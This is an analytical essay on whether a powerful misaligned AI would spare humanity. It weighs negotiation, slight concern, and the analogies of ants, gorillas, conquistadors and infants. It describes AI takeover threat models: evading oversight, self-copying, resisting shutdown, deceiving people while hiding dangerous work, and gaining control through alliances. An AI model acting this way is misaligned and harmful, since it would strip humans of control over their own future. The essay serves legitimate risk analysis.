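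Whether a stronger agent could safely take a weaker agent's resources depends on which other agents would object. Barnett has argued in online discussions that an AI with goals unlike ours would be more likely to negotiate than fight. On this view, an AI that can own property and sell its work can buy what it wants without the risks of a takeover. Other agents would have reasons to punish theft, because they rely on secure property to make long-term plans, and today's AI systems will become outdated and need protection from newer ones.

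In the earlier example, suppose other agents would fine the AI half a million joules for a failed seizure. It would then need about a one-in-three chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, instead of one in a thousand. If they would also make it give back whatever it took, it would have nothing to gain. With the contract and property rights that Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose, the AI could also lose the value of future trade.

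This protection works only if the other agents are willing to enforce human property rights in particular. AI systems could respect one another's property while agreeing that humans have none, since humans and machines are easy to tell apart. An AI that expected to become outdated would object only if it thought its successors might later deny it property rights too. Even if every AI obeyed the law, AIs could outbid people for land until those who had sold theirs could no longer afford to live anywhere.

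One critic of Barnett accepts that negotiation may be the best course for both sides, but doubts that people would get enough from it. As the bargaining range implies, people could demand no more than the AI would lose by fighting them. Housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take about 4 per cent of the world's land, and farming uses about a third. If AI systems eventually use resources across the solar system, people will need only a tiny share of the total. But an AI that wants to expand quickly has the most use for Earth's resources at the start, when people would still need a large share of them.

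## Would a little concern be enough to spare the weaker?

A powerful agent with nothing to fear from people and nothing to gain from trading with them might still leave them alone because it cares about them slightly. Humanity needs very little compared with what such an agent could have, so almost any amount of concern might seem to be enough. This hope is more modest than most because it doesn't require anyone to build an AI that puts people first.

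### A gap in the shell

Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with collectors but leaves a gap so that sunlight still reaches Earth. If R is Earth's radius (6,400 kilometres) and d is its distance from the Sun (150 million kilometres), the planet intercepts

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

of the Sun's output, which is about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), compares asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but he has no reason to hand the money over. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence that doesn't care about people to keep the sunlight for the same reason. Arnault would buy a $77 cookie if he wanted it, but his wealth would have very little to do with that choice.

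The comparison applies only to an agent with a λ of zero, and Yudkowsky claims no more for it than that. He adds that if engineers could make a superintelligence care about people, the solar system wouldn't need to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, or roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Growing their food takes much more, because crops store only a small part of the light that falls on them.)

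He also doubts that every superintelligence would be content with a few gigawatts. If an AI escaped to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. So one AI's concern for people protects them only if that AI can restrain any AIs that don't share that concern.

Sunlight may also be the wrong thing to measure. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that computers need mass and energy. To spare Earth, an agent that wanted to take the Sun apart would have to leave it burning or light the planet some other way.

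### How much concern is enough?

The concern weight makes it possible to work out how much an agent would leave. Suppose a strong agent controls everything, a total of 1, and leaves a share s to the weaker side. Both sides have diminishing returns, so the agent's own objective is worth √(1 − s) and the weaker side's welfare is √s. The agent chooses s to make

√(1 − s) + λ√s

as large as possible. It stops giving when a little more would subtract as much from the first term as it adds to the second, that is, when 1/(2√(1 − s)) equals λ/(2√s). This gives

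s = λ² / (1 + λ²)

An agent with a λ of 0.1 leaves about 1 per cent of everything, and one with a λ of 0.001 leaves about a millionth. An agent needs a λ of only about 0.00002 to leave Earth's share of sunlight.

Other assumptions about returns give very different answers.

| Strong agent's returns | Weaker side's returns | Share the agent leaves | λ needed to leave Earth's sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
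| Diminishing | Diminishing | λ² / (1 + λ²) | about 0.00002 |
| Constant | Diminishing | λ² / 4 | about 0.00004 |
| Diminishing | Constant | nothing if λ is below 0.5 | just over 0.5 |
| Constant | Constant | nothing if λ is below 1 | more than 1 |

An agent that always wants more can still leave something for the weaker side, as the second row shows. It matters more how the weaker side's benefit grows with its resources. If the benefit grows as the square root of resources, a small amount helps people who have nothing so much that even a slightly concerned agent will provide it. But if every unit of resources brings the same benefit, the first is no more valuable to them than any other, and slight concern won't stop the agent from keeping it.

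Survival may be closer to all or nothing. Suppose people live if they get Earth's share of the sunlight and die if they get less, and their survival counts as 1. An agent with constant returns then spares them whenever λ is above 0.00000000045. People who say that any concern at all would be enough probably have this case in mind.

All these numbers are illustrations, since nobody knows what shape an AI's values would have. The thresholds depend on the scale, which here sets the value of having everything at 1 for each side. The model also assumes that a single agent makes the decision, is in no hurry, and understands welfare as the weaker side does.

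### Would an AI care at all?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the case for slight concern in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, the 2023 post in which Soares argued that an indifferent AI would destroy life. Christiano guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against people would decide whether it killed them. He complained that Soares had not addressed whether an AI would have such a preference.

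A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano observed that people spend far more than that on things they care about only slightly, such as preserving the environment or treating fictional characters well. He thought humans would give more than a millionth of their resources to helping whatever weaker agents happened to exist. Humans are our only example of a mind able to make that choice, so he found it odd to be confident that an AI would care a million times less.

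He also gave reasons to expect an AI to have some concern for people. A mind with many messy, separate preferences has many chances to include one about people. Developers also train AI systems to imitate humans and to behave kindly towards them, and a trace of real kindness would rarely make a system do worse in training.

Soares thinks that making an AI care even a little, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the entire alignment problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. When a reader asked about language models that seem to care, he replied that a system can predict how a caring person would sound without caring itself.

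Yudkowsky traced human kindness to particular features of our history, such as trading favours, living among relatives and using empathy to predict what others will do. An AI doesn't share that history. Christiano thought this argument supported the opposite conclusion, because if ten ordinary features of human life all encouraged kindness, another kind of mind would probably have some features that encouraged it too.

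The Arnault essay suggests another reply to the argument from messy preferences. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune at random, $77 at a time, he could buy fewer than three billion things, and Yudkowsky notes that there are far more possible things than that. Similarly, an AI with a billion random whims would probably have none about human survival. But an AI's attitudes towards humans may not be left to chance, because humans built it, it learned from their writing, and it has dealt with them throughout its existence. Christiano's argument depends on this. Being prominent in an AI's training makes it more likely that the AI has some attitude towards people, but the attitude may not be kind.

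Christiano conceded that a system would eventually stop being kind if developers kept training it, after it became very capable, on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap. Soares conceded at least a one in a thousand chance that an AI with random drives would keep existing people around and alter them to suit itself. They remained far apart on whether an AI would care at all. Christiano thought the chance that it wouldn't could be as high as 50 per cent, but not 90. Humans are the only known case, and they show some kindness. One species is weak evidence that kindness is common among minds, but it makes it hard to be nearly certain that kindness is rare.

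### Animals that people like

Horses are still around although few people need them for work. Soares agrees that they survive because some humans enjoy having them around. He also agrees that an AI would let people live if it felt the same way about them and liked them more than anything it could make from them.

However, people's affection for horses did not stop their numbers from falling by 85 per cent. The same fall would reduce 8 billion people to 1.2 billion. People also decide where the remaining horses are kept and whether they breed.

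People's concern for cows is an example of a small positive λ. Christiano thinks people care slightly about what cows want and wouldn't kill them for a trivial reason, but people kill them in large numbers for beef. His argument relies only on the reluctance to kill for a trivial reason, because he thinks an AI would gain very little by killing humans. If the gain were larger, the same slight concern would not protect humans.

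People also protect endangered species while doing very little for individual animals. A conservation programme that kept a few hundred healthy tigers might count as a success whatever happened to the rest. An AI could care about humanity in the same way, and most people would find little comfort in that.

### Caring about nearly the right thing

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". He doesn't find this reassuring, because the AI might satisfy that concern with a copy of us that it had improved to its own taste, and he counts that as killing us.

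Suppose an AI sets aside 1,000 watts for people. It values a simulated person who runs on 1 watt as much as a living one who needs 100. It can support ten living people or a thousand simulated ones, so it chooses the simulations. If its concern grows and it sets aside 2,000 watts, it runs two thousand simulations and still supports no living people. In the model, a larger λ helps the weaker side only if the agent values what the weaker side values.

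Yudkowsky and Soares give many other examples of how an AI's concern for people could go wrong in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wishes for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They add that people who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and suspect that an AI fond of humans would want to change some things about them too.

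Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes trying something else if the creatures you are trying to help hate what you are doing. He argued that you can ask people whether they want to die without first solving the philosophy of welfare, and that respecting their choices often means leaving them to run their own lives. Soares was more worried about help that people would accept. They might agree to each change in turn and end up somewhere they would never have chosen at the start.

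Some of these examples are much worse than others. People living under the values of the 2020s would be alive, and many might be content. Yudkowsky and Soares are asking what it would take for humanity to have a wonderful future, which requires much more than survival. Their examples are strong evidence that an AI with slight concern for people wouldn't give them the future they want, but weaker evidence that it would let them die. The simulations are the more serious case, because there the AI can get what it cares about with fewer resources if it doesn't keep people alive.

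Even an AI that cared about living people might keep them alive using few of its resources. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), Ryan Greenblatt observes that such an AI could boil the oceans while people lived in a shelter. He guesses that preserving Earth would take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies of their brains might take about a trillionth.

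### When a month matters

An AI that spared people would probably lose mainly time. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industrial growth would wreck Earth's climate, which he considers a more plausible danger than a shell around the Sun. To avoid wrecking the climate, an AI would have to build more slowly, and he guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

A patient agent with a very long future loses little by waiting a month. If each year of delay puts one ten-billionth of the resources it could ever reach out of range, a month's delay loses it about 8 parts in a trillion. But if the agent is impatient, and values anything it gets a year later 10 per cent less, a month's delay lowers the value of its whole future by about 0.9 per cent. It would then need about a billion times as much concern to wait.

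Rivalry can have the same effect on a patient agent. Suppose two equally matched AIs are each doubling their industry every month, and will eventually divide everything in proportion to what they have built. If one of them pauses for a month to keep Earth liveable, its share falls from a half to a third, even though the two AIs together lose almost nothing by the delay. Both could keep their halves by pausing together, if each could trust the other to do it.

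Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. Soares expects fights over resources to be short, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive lead. That lead would leave the AI without a rival, but a weak AI would still have to win first. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or find that it couldn't be safe from them without killing them. Slight concern for people would do little to stop it if its success were at stake.

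Greenblatt adds that an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small aims unrelated to their main business, even when those aims need few resources, though an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at it. He also notes that impatience can help humanity earlier on, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a takeover that takes years and more reason to accept a deal now.

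### One person's estimates

Greenblatt tried to estimate these possibilities for cases in which misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power, excluding those where they gained it through deals with humans that the AIs keep. He guesses that around 50 per cent of people alive today would die in expectation, and that the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

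He starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a small motive isn't enough, because of impatience, rivalry or error. That leaves about a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He then allows for AIs that care much more, and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, before estimating the danger from industrial growth.

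| Cause of death | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| AIs that want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | not given (about 25% of people die in expectation) | 5% |

The chances of extinction add up to roughly 25 per cent. In the other 75 per cent of cases he expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which brings the overall expected share of deaths to about half. His definition of death includes changing people beyond recognition without their consent, so some of the people counted as dead would still be physically alive.

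The 85 per cent reflects more than λ, because it also counts AIs that have no concern for people but spare them because somebody else, such as aliens the AIs meet later, would reward them for it. Christiano suggests that humans might offer such a reward themselves, by simulating AIs that wrongly believe they have won and rewarding the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in a simulation would then have a reason to be kind. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain scans to sell to aliens, but he doesn't think this is what people hope for when they ask whether an AI would leave them alone.

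One reader who replied to Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would have even a small motive at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 12 per cent instead of 85 in the calculation lowers the chance that a small motive exists and works from about 70 per cent to about 10. The result depends almost entirely on that first guess, which nobody has a good way to check.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin thinks the outcome would be closer to all or nothing. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. His estimates imply that about 89 per cent of people would die if AI took over. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an AI that cared slightly about people would be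 choosing how many survived, which nobody does in a crash.

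## What does the comparison with ants assume?

Several well-known speakers used the comparison with ants after Hawking. In the TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) warned that people might build machines that treat us the way we treat ants. Davey (2016) quotes him as saying that people don't hate ants but wipe them out "without a qualm" when the ants get badly in the way of something people want.

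In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark retold the story of the dam in almost the same words as Hawking, whose answers Tegmark had published online. He also repeated Hawking's contrast between malice and competence to Big Think. In Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, he asks whether the interviewer would stomp on an ant on the pavement just for kicks, and he brings in the dam only after the interviewer says no.

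In Elon Musk's version of the comparison, the ants are in the way of a road. *The AI logic bomb problem* (Marton, 2018) quotes him as saying that if an AI has a goal and humanity is in the way, it will destroy humanity "as a matter of course without even thinking ...". The journalist Kara Swisher later reminded him that he used to compare people to an AI's house cats. People feed cats because they like them, so Musk's change from cats to ants lowered the concern weight from positive to zero, even though cats are hardly more able than ants to stop a road.

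### A counterexample or a forecast

Musk told Swisher that the anthill described a risk and not a prediction. Speakers often blur the two.

The flooded anthill is a case of destruction without hatred, and one such case is enough to refute the general claim that a powerful agent would destroy us only if it hated us. It doesn't matter here that ants can't talk or that they didn't build the dam's owner, and a flooded molehill would work equally well as an example.

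The details of the ant comparison matter when someone uses it to forecast what will happen to humans. Sam Harris did this when he added that the slightest divergence between the machines' goals and ours could destroy us. Whether he is right depends on why the ants die and whether the same reasons would apply to people. Grace worries that people who make the comparison get the details wrong, even if their conclusion turns out to be right.

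The forecast rests on eight assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it hold of ants? | Would it hold of humans facing advanced AI? | Does the difference make humans safer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides need the same space | Yes, at the dam site | Probably, for land and energy on Earth | Less safe: ants can live in the cracks of a pavement, but people need farmland |
| The weaker side cannot resist | Nearly | Not at first, perhaps later | Safer, while people can still do damage |
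| It cannot communicate | Yes | No | Safer if talking leads to deals, less safe if it lets an AI deceive people |
| It has nothing to offer | No, but we can rarely ask for it | No at first, more nearly yes as machines improve | Safer for as long as an AI needs human work |
| It poses no threat | Mostly | No, since people can switch machines off and build rivals | Less safe |
| The stronger side gives it no weight | Mostly, though some people step around ants | Unknown | Safer if an AI cares about people and wants roughly what they want for themselves |
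| It had no part in making the stronger side | Yes | No | Safer if developers get the goals right |
| The stronger side acts as one | No | Unknown | Could go either way |

Resistance, bargaining, concern and well-chosen goals can each protect the weaker side on their own, so humans share the ants' fate only if all four fail. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 50 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all four happen together about 6 per cent of the time. But a very wide gap in power could defeat resistance and also leave people with nothing to bargain with, and a single mistake in training could give an AI the wrong goals and no concern for anyone. If each of those pairs always fails together, but the two pairs are independent, the chance rises to 25 per cent. Counting the ways in which people differ from ants therefore isn't enough, because the risk also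 depends on whether the protections would fail together.

### Abilities that ants don't have

Ants can be useful to people. Grace notes that people have used them to control farm pests since about 400 AD. She adds that even a creature with no skills can be worth talking to, because if it moves aside when asked, nobody has to go to the effort of killing it.

Moving aside helps only if there is somewhere to go. Language also exposes people to harms that ants don't face, because an AI that can make people an offer can also trick them, bribe them or turn them against each other.

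The ability to fight back has even more mixed effects. In the earlier example of an anthill on a ridge above the water, a builder would have to give up 3 units to destroy the ants, so an indifferent builder left them alone. Now suppose the ants have a 5 per cent chance of wrecking a dam worth 100 units. The expected loss from leaving them alone is 5, which is more than 3, so the indifferent builder destroys them even though they aren't in the way. If the ants could also make the builder give up 6 units to destroy them, they would be safe again. The power to do harm protects the weaker side only when it adds more to the stronger side's losses from attacking than to its gains.

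Humans could threaten an AI by switching it off or by building another one. They may therefore be in most danger when they can still do these things but an AI would no longer lose much by attacking them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the feared rogue AI as one that could evade oversight, copy itself and resist shutdown. An AI that could do all this would have less reason to remove people, though people would also be less able to defend themselves. Goldstein leaves such extreme gaps in power out of his theory of war. If the gap were that large, people really would be in the ants' position, safe only where they weren't in the way.

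The number of strong agents also matters. Suppose ten AIs each have an independent 20 per cent chance of caring enough about people to protect them. If one friendly AI can shelter everybody, people have about an 89 per cent chance of finding one, compared with 20 per cent if there were only one AI. But if any of the ten could ruin the climate by itself, all ten have to care enough to hold back, and the chance of that is about one in ten million.

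### If ants had made us

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer concedes in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that the comparison is "very much broken" in one respect. Humans and ants both evolved, but we make AI. That ought to be our greatest advantage over the ants, who never had a chance to decide what humans would want.

Conitzer asks how much good it would have done them. He imagines that ants had somehow given humans goals that serve ants, as ants themselves understand their interests, and he writes a series of short memoirs by the humans who result:

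- Humans build bridges for the colonies and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when the ants start dying in large numbers they have no idea what to do.
- Humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters close to a colony. They breed anteaters on huge farms, release them beside the nests and then spear them, though not always before the anteaters have eaten.
- Humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but may take only actions that ants would recognise. They turn infected ants away from the nest, but they may not develop a fungicide, and many colonies collapse.

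People who worry about badly specified goals usually pick examples whose outcome seems obvious in hindsight, such as a machine that turns everything into paperclips. Conitzer's ants, by contrast, could not have foreseen the anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them even afterwards. He thinks the makers of a vastly superior AI would be in the same position, because it would have options they could not conceive of. If they limit it to actions they understand, they lose most of the help it could give, and if they don't, they can't foresee what it will do.

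These stories assume that the gap between AI and humans will be as wide as the one between humans and ants, and they are not evidence about how AI will turn out. In answers that Tegmark published, Hawking said that machines might eventually exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails. Conitzer also considers a much smaller gap, in which an AI understands every subject about as well as a gifted person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning with effort and still take a useful part in decisions. He isn't persuaded that progress will stop there, but he doesn't claim to know.

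He thinks an AI that is far ahead of us in some ways and behind in others is more realistic than the small gap. Such an AI might be able to design and release an organism that killed everyone, but be unable to keep itself running for more than a year. The comparison with ants doesn't help much here, because humans are far better than ants at nearly everything that matters in a conflict between them.

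### From one nest to a species

A dam destroys the nests in one valley. *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss, Nooten et al., 2022) estimates that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or roughly 2.5 million for every person. If builders destroyed a billion nests of 10,000 ants each, they would kill 0.05 per cent of the world's ants.

Musk goes from road builders destroying one anthill to AI destroying all of humanity, and the example doesn't justify that step. Humans are far stronger than ants and mostly indifferent to them, yet ants still live almost everywhere. If we can predict a whole species' fate from the comparison, we should predict that it survives.

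But ants may have survived for reasons that would not protect us. They are small enough to live in the space we leave them, including our gardens and walls. They also need breathable air, living soil and moderate temperatures. People preserve these conditions for themselves, which helps ants too, but a machine may not need any of them.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, explains how hard it would be to kill everyone. A few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species, and a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000. Suppose an AI took 99 per cent of the land and left the rest unharmed. At today's population density, the remaining 1 per cent would hold about 80 million people. This would be the worst disaster in history, but humanity would survive. If the AI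 instead altered something everyone shares, such as the air or sunlight, there would be no unaffected land left to live on.

The forecast of extinction therefore needs the further premise that the AI's actions or their side effects will reach every place where people could live. Sienicki and Sienicki also say extinction needs a separate argument, because people are widely dispersed and some could adapt even to severe disruption. They distinguish it from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any real influence over its future and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may remain alive and even prosperous. Ants illustrate disempowerment much better than extinction, since there are 20 quadrillion of them and they have no influence over where people build.

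### Would extinction have to be deliberate?

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a RAND study led by Vermeer, seems to contradict the idea of destruction without malice. Vermeer's team set out to test the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

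They examined three methods. Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, because the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not target every person, irradiate all the farmland or throw up as much ash as the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. A combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. The most serious threat was industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce in a year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable.

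According to Vermeer, an AI could not cause human extinction by accident. It would have to aim for extinction, control the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after humans were gone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that extinction "would not be a plausible outcome unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome".

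An AI could intend to cause human extinction without being hostile, much as a soldier can aim to kill without hatred. Its purpose might be to make sure that nobody built a rival. None of Vermeer's four conditions requires the AI to value human deaths for their own sake, although he jokes about a "superevil AI". He also thinks that developers could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps without meaning to.

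According to The Sociable, the study treats intent as necessary because releasing enough of the gases would require hiding the work from human observers, which nobody could do unintentionally. But the work would need hiding only if those observers could stop it. An AI whose factories gave off 10 megatons a year as waste would release 300 megatons in thirty years, and if people had no power over the factories, it wouldn't need to hide anything.

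The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had looked at the wrong stage, because those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million people, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150. The Observatory argues that an AI might take control with similarly few deaths and could then cause extinction by any means, over any length of time. The Rotterdam figure excludes the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting. The surrender shows only how few deaths it can take to lose control, and the Observatory itself says that extinction would follow "if desired".

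An agent could use most of a planet's resources without desiring to. Its industry would produce heat as well as gases. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If an AI's industry started at 20 terawatts, ran on nuclear fusion and doubled its power use every year, it would use more than 80,000 terawatts after twelve years, and nearly all of that would end up as heat. This would warm the planet by roughly 35°C on average, before counting the further warming from extra water vapour in the air, and growth could continue.

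Christiano worried about this kind of side effect from rapid industrial growth, and it would reach the scale that the comparison assumes, which a single dam would not. The AI would have to want that much energy, produce it on Earth and see nothing wrong with the heat. People would also notice the warming years before it killed them, so they would have to be powerless to stop it by then. The constraints that RAND describes make it hard for an AI to gain that much power over people, but they would do little to restrain one that already had it.

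## What do comparisons with gorillas, conquered peoples and infants add?

Gorillas have fared worse than ants alongside humans. They are few, they can't live in pavement cracks as ants can, and their survival depends on what people do with their forests. Stuart Russell named the danger of ending up like them the *gorilla problem*. According to Campanella (2024), the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by pure chance about ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98 per cent of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world.

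The gorilla comparison changes two of the assumptions behind the anthill comparison. Gorillas' ancestors did produce the more powerful side, humans, but had no say in what humans would want. People like gorillas far more than they like ants, so the concern weight is probably positive. Gorillas are also physically much stronger than people, so human power clearly doesn't come from muscle.

### The second species argument

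The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, turned the same worry into an explicit argument. He fears that humanity could become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. He claims there is a significant chance of this unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, and breaks the claim into four premises:

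1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will conflict with ours, so that they aim for outcomes we would not want.
4. They will gain control of humanity's future as a result.

For the second premise, Ngo argues that many kinds of training reward goal-directed behaviour, and that the goals will sometimes grow in scope. For the third, he argues that human desires are complicated and that developers lack good tools for shaping an AI's goals. The fourth depends on how fast AI develops, how well people can see what it is doing, how tightly they restrict it, and whether they can cooperate.

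Ngo is most confident in the first premise, then the fourth, the third and the second, assuming in each case that the earlier premises hold. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if he gave them 95, 80, 70 and 60 per cent in that order, the chance that all four are true would be about 32 per cent, although each is more likely than not.

The gorilla comparison mainly supports the fourth premise. It illustrates how a more intelligent species with its own goals can end up in control, but it doesn't show whether an AI will have such goals. Ngo points out that humans succeeded through a "relentless drive to survive and thrive" as well as intelligence. Humans got that drive from evolution, so an AI would need some other source for it. He concedes that his arguments about AI goals may rely too much on anthropomorphism, though he doesn't see how to reason about generally intelligent systems without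 it.

The research group AI Impacts lists two further objections. First, calculators do sums better than any human but don't dominate us, so superiority at one mental task isn't enough for dominance. Second, humans may owe their position less to individual brains than to culture, which lets them store and pass on what they learn. If so, being clever is less likely to give a machine control of the world. But AI systems learn from human writing and can share what they learn with copies of themselves, and Ngo expects this kind of cultural learning among AIs to matter a great deal.

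AI Impacts also quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who uses the argument when he has only two sentences to explain the risk. He sums it up as advice to chimpanzees to be careful about inventing humans, and calls it "very far from airtight."

### What people did to other species

Whether gorillas are a good example of harm without hostility depends on what people did to them. *The direct drivers of recent global anthropogenic biodiversity loss* (2022) combined studies that compared the causes of species decline. Changes in land and sea use ranked first, followed by direct exploitation, such as hunting and fishing, and then pollution. The order differs in the oceans. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses the state of nature, also ranked changes in land and sea use first in 2019. The Ecologist's *A million species threatened* reports that the expansion of farming is one of the main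 forces behind these changes.

A farmer who clears a forest wants the land, and the animals die without his intending it. A hunter means to kill, but usually for meat or money. Neither has to be hostile to the animals, though only the farmer resembles the dam builder, who also causes harm without intending it.

Gorillas are a less clear example of harm as a side effect than many other species, because hunting for meat and the Ebola virus have probably hurt them at least as much as the loss of forest. Although mountain gorillas are no better at defending themselves than they were in the 1980s, their numbers have grown since then from a few hundred to a little over 1,000, largely because rangers guard them from poachers and vets treat them when they are ill.

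### Conquest by a few hundred men

Nobody can negotiate with a gorilla, and people are far more intelligent than gorillas. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked at cases where the two sides were much closer in intelligence.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he captured the capital of the Aztecs, whose empire had several million people. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, told the emperor that he came in peace, and took him hostage when they met. By 1513 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand men and sometimes against enemies who had more cannons.

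Kokotajlo wrote *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* in response to a simple model of conquest, in which an AI that started in a laboratory with few resources would need godlike technology to overpower everyone else. The Spaniards had no such technology. Many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they were nearly wiped out several times.

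Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors won largely through diplomacy. Each victory brought them allies to use in the next battle, so they never had to defeat everyone at once. A force of 500 that doubled with each alliance would reach 128,000 after eight alliances. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. By analogy, Kokotajlo imagines people with AI advisers defeating people without them, and the AI advisers becoming the real rulers by the end.

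The conquered peoples could talk, trade and fight, but they still lost. Talking even helped Pizarro get close enough to kidnap the emperor. Local allies benefited from their deals with the Spaniards at first, but the Spaniards later broke the treaties and took control of the whole region. This is the commitment problem again, because no one could hold the Spaniards to their promises once the Aztecs had fallen. The deals weren't worthless, though, since one reader of Kokotajlo's talk noted that the Tlaxcalans, Cortés's most important allies, kept a favoured status after the conquest.

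Critics replied that disease was the main cause of these conquests. Smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did, killing their emperor and his heir and setting off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Europeans also failed to conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, when they had quinine to protect them from malaria. Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption, at least", but withdrew it after reading three long histories. He points out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. That is true, but Afonso's is the only case without an epidemic, and it is also the least like a takeover, because he only wanted ports and didn't try to rule the empires behind them.

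By some estimates, disease killed 90 per cent or more of the native population of the Americas. The conquerors mostly didn't intend this, and it often hurt their interests, since they wanted living people to work and pay tribute. The largest part of the disaster was therefore closer to a side effect than to a massacre, although war and forced labour made the epidemics deadlier.

The conquerors were not merely indifferent. Winter's *Conquest* describes a 1542 account by the Dominican priest Bartolomé de Las Casas, in which conquistadors slaughter largely peaceful people and take pleasure in cruelty. Las Casas was campaigning against these abuses and had reason to choose the worst cases, but he had seen some of them himself. Gardiner's *The Aztec Empire* adds that Spanish writers portrayed the native population as childlike to make the conquest look just. Greed for gold fits a concern weight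 of zero, but pleasure in cruelty doesn't. The conquests are therefore good evidence that a modest advantage can be enough to take control, but weak evidence about how a purely indifferent agent would use that control.

### Mothers and babies

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that in August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, proposed giving AI something like a mother's care for her child instead of trying to dominate it. Hinton expects any smart agent to seek survival and more control, and he thinks attempts to keep AI submissive will fail. According to Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, he said that the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

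The comparison with infants keeps the large gap in power but changes the stronger side's motives. Hinton asks for much more than the slight concern that might lead AIs to leave Earth its sunlight. In 2026 he said that AIs should "care more about us than they do about themselves", as quoted in BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*. If both sides' welfare is measured on the same scale, this means a concern weight above 1. He also thinks only such AIs could protect people from AIs that don't care about them.

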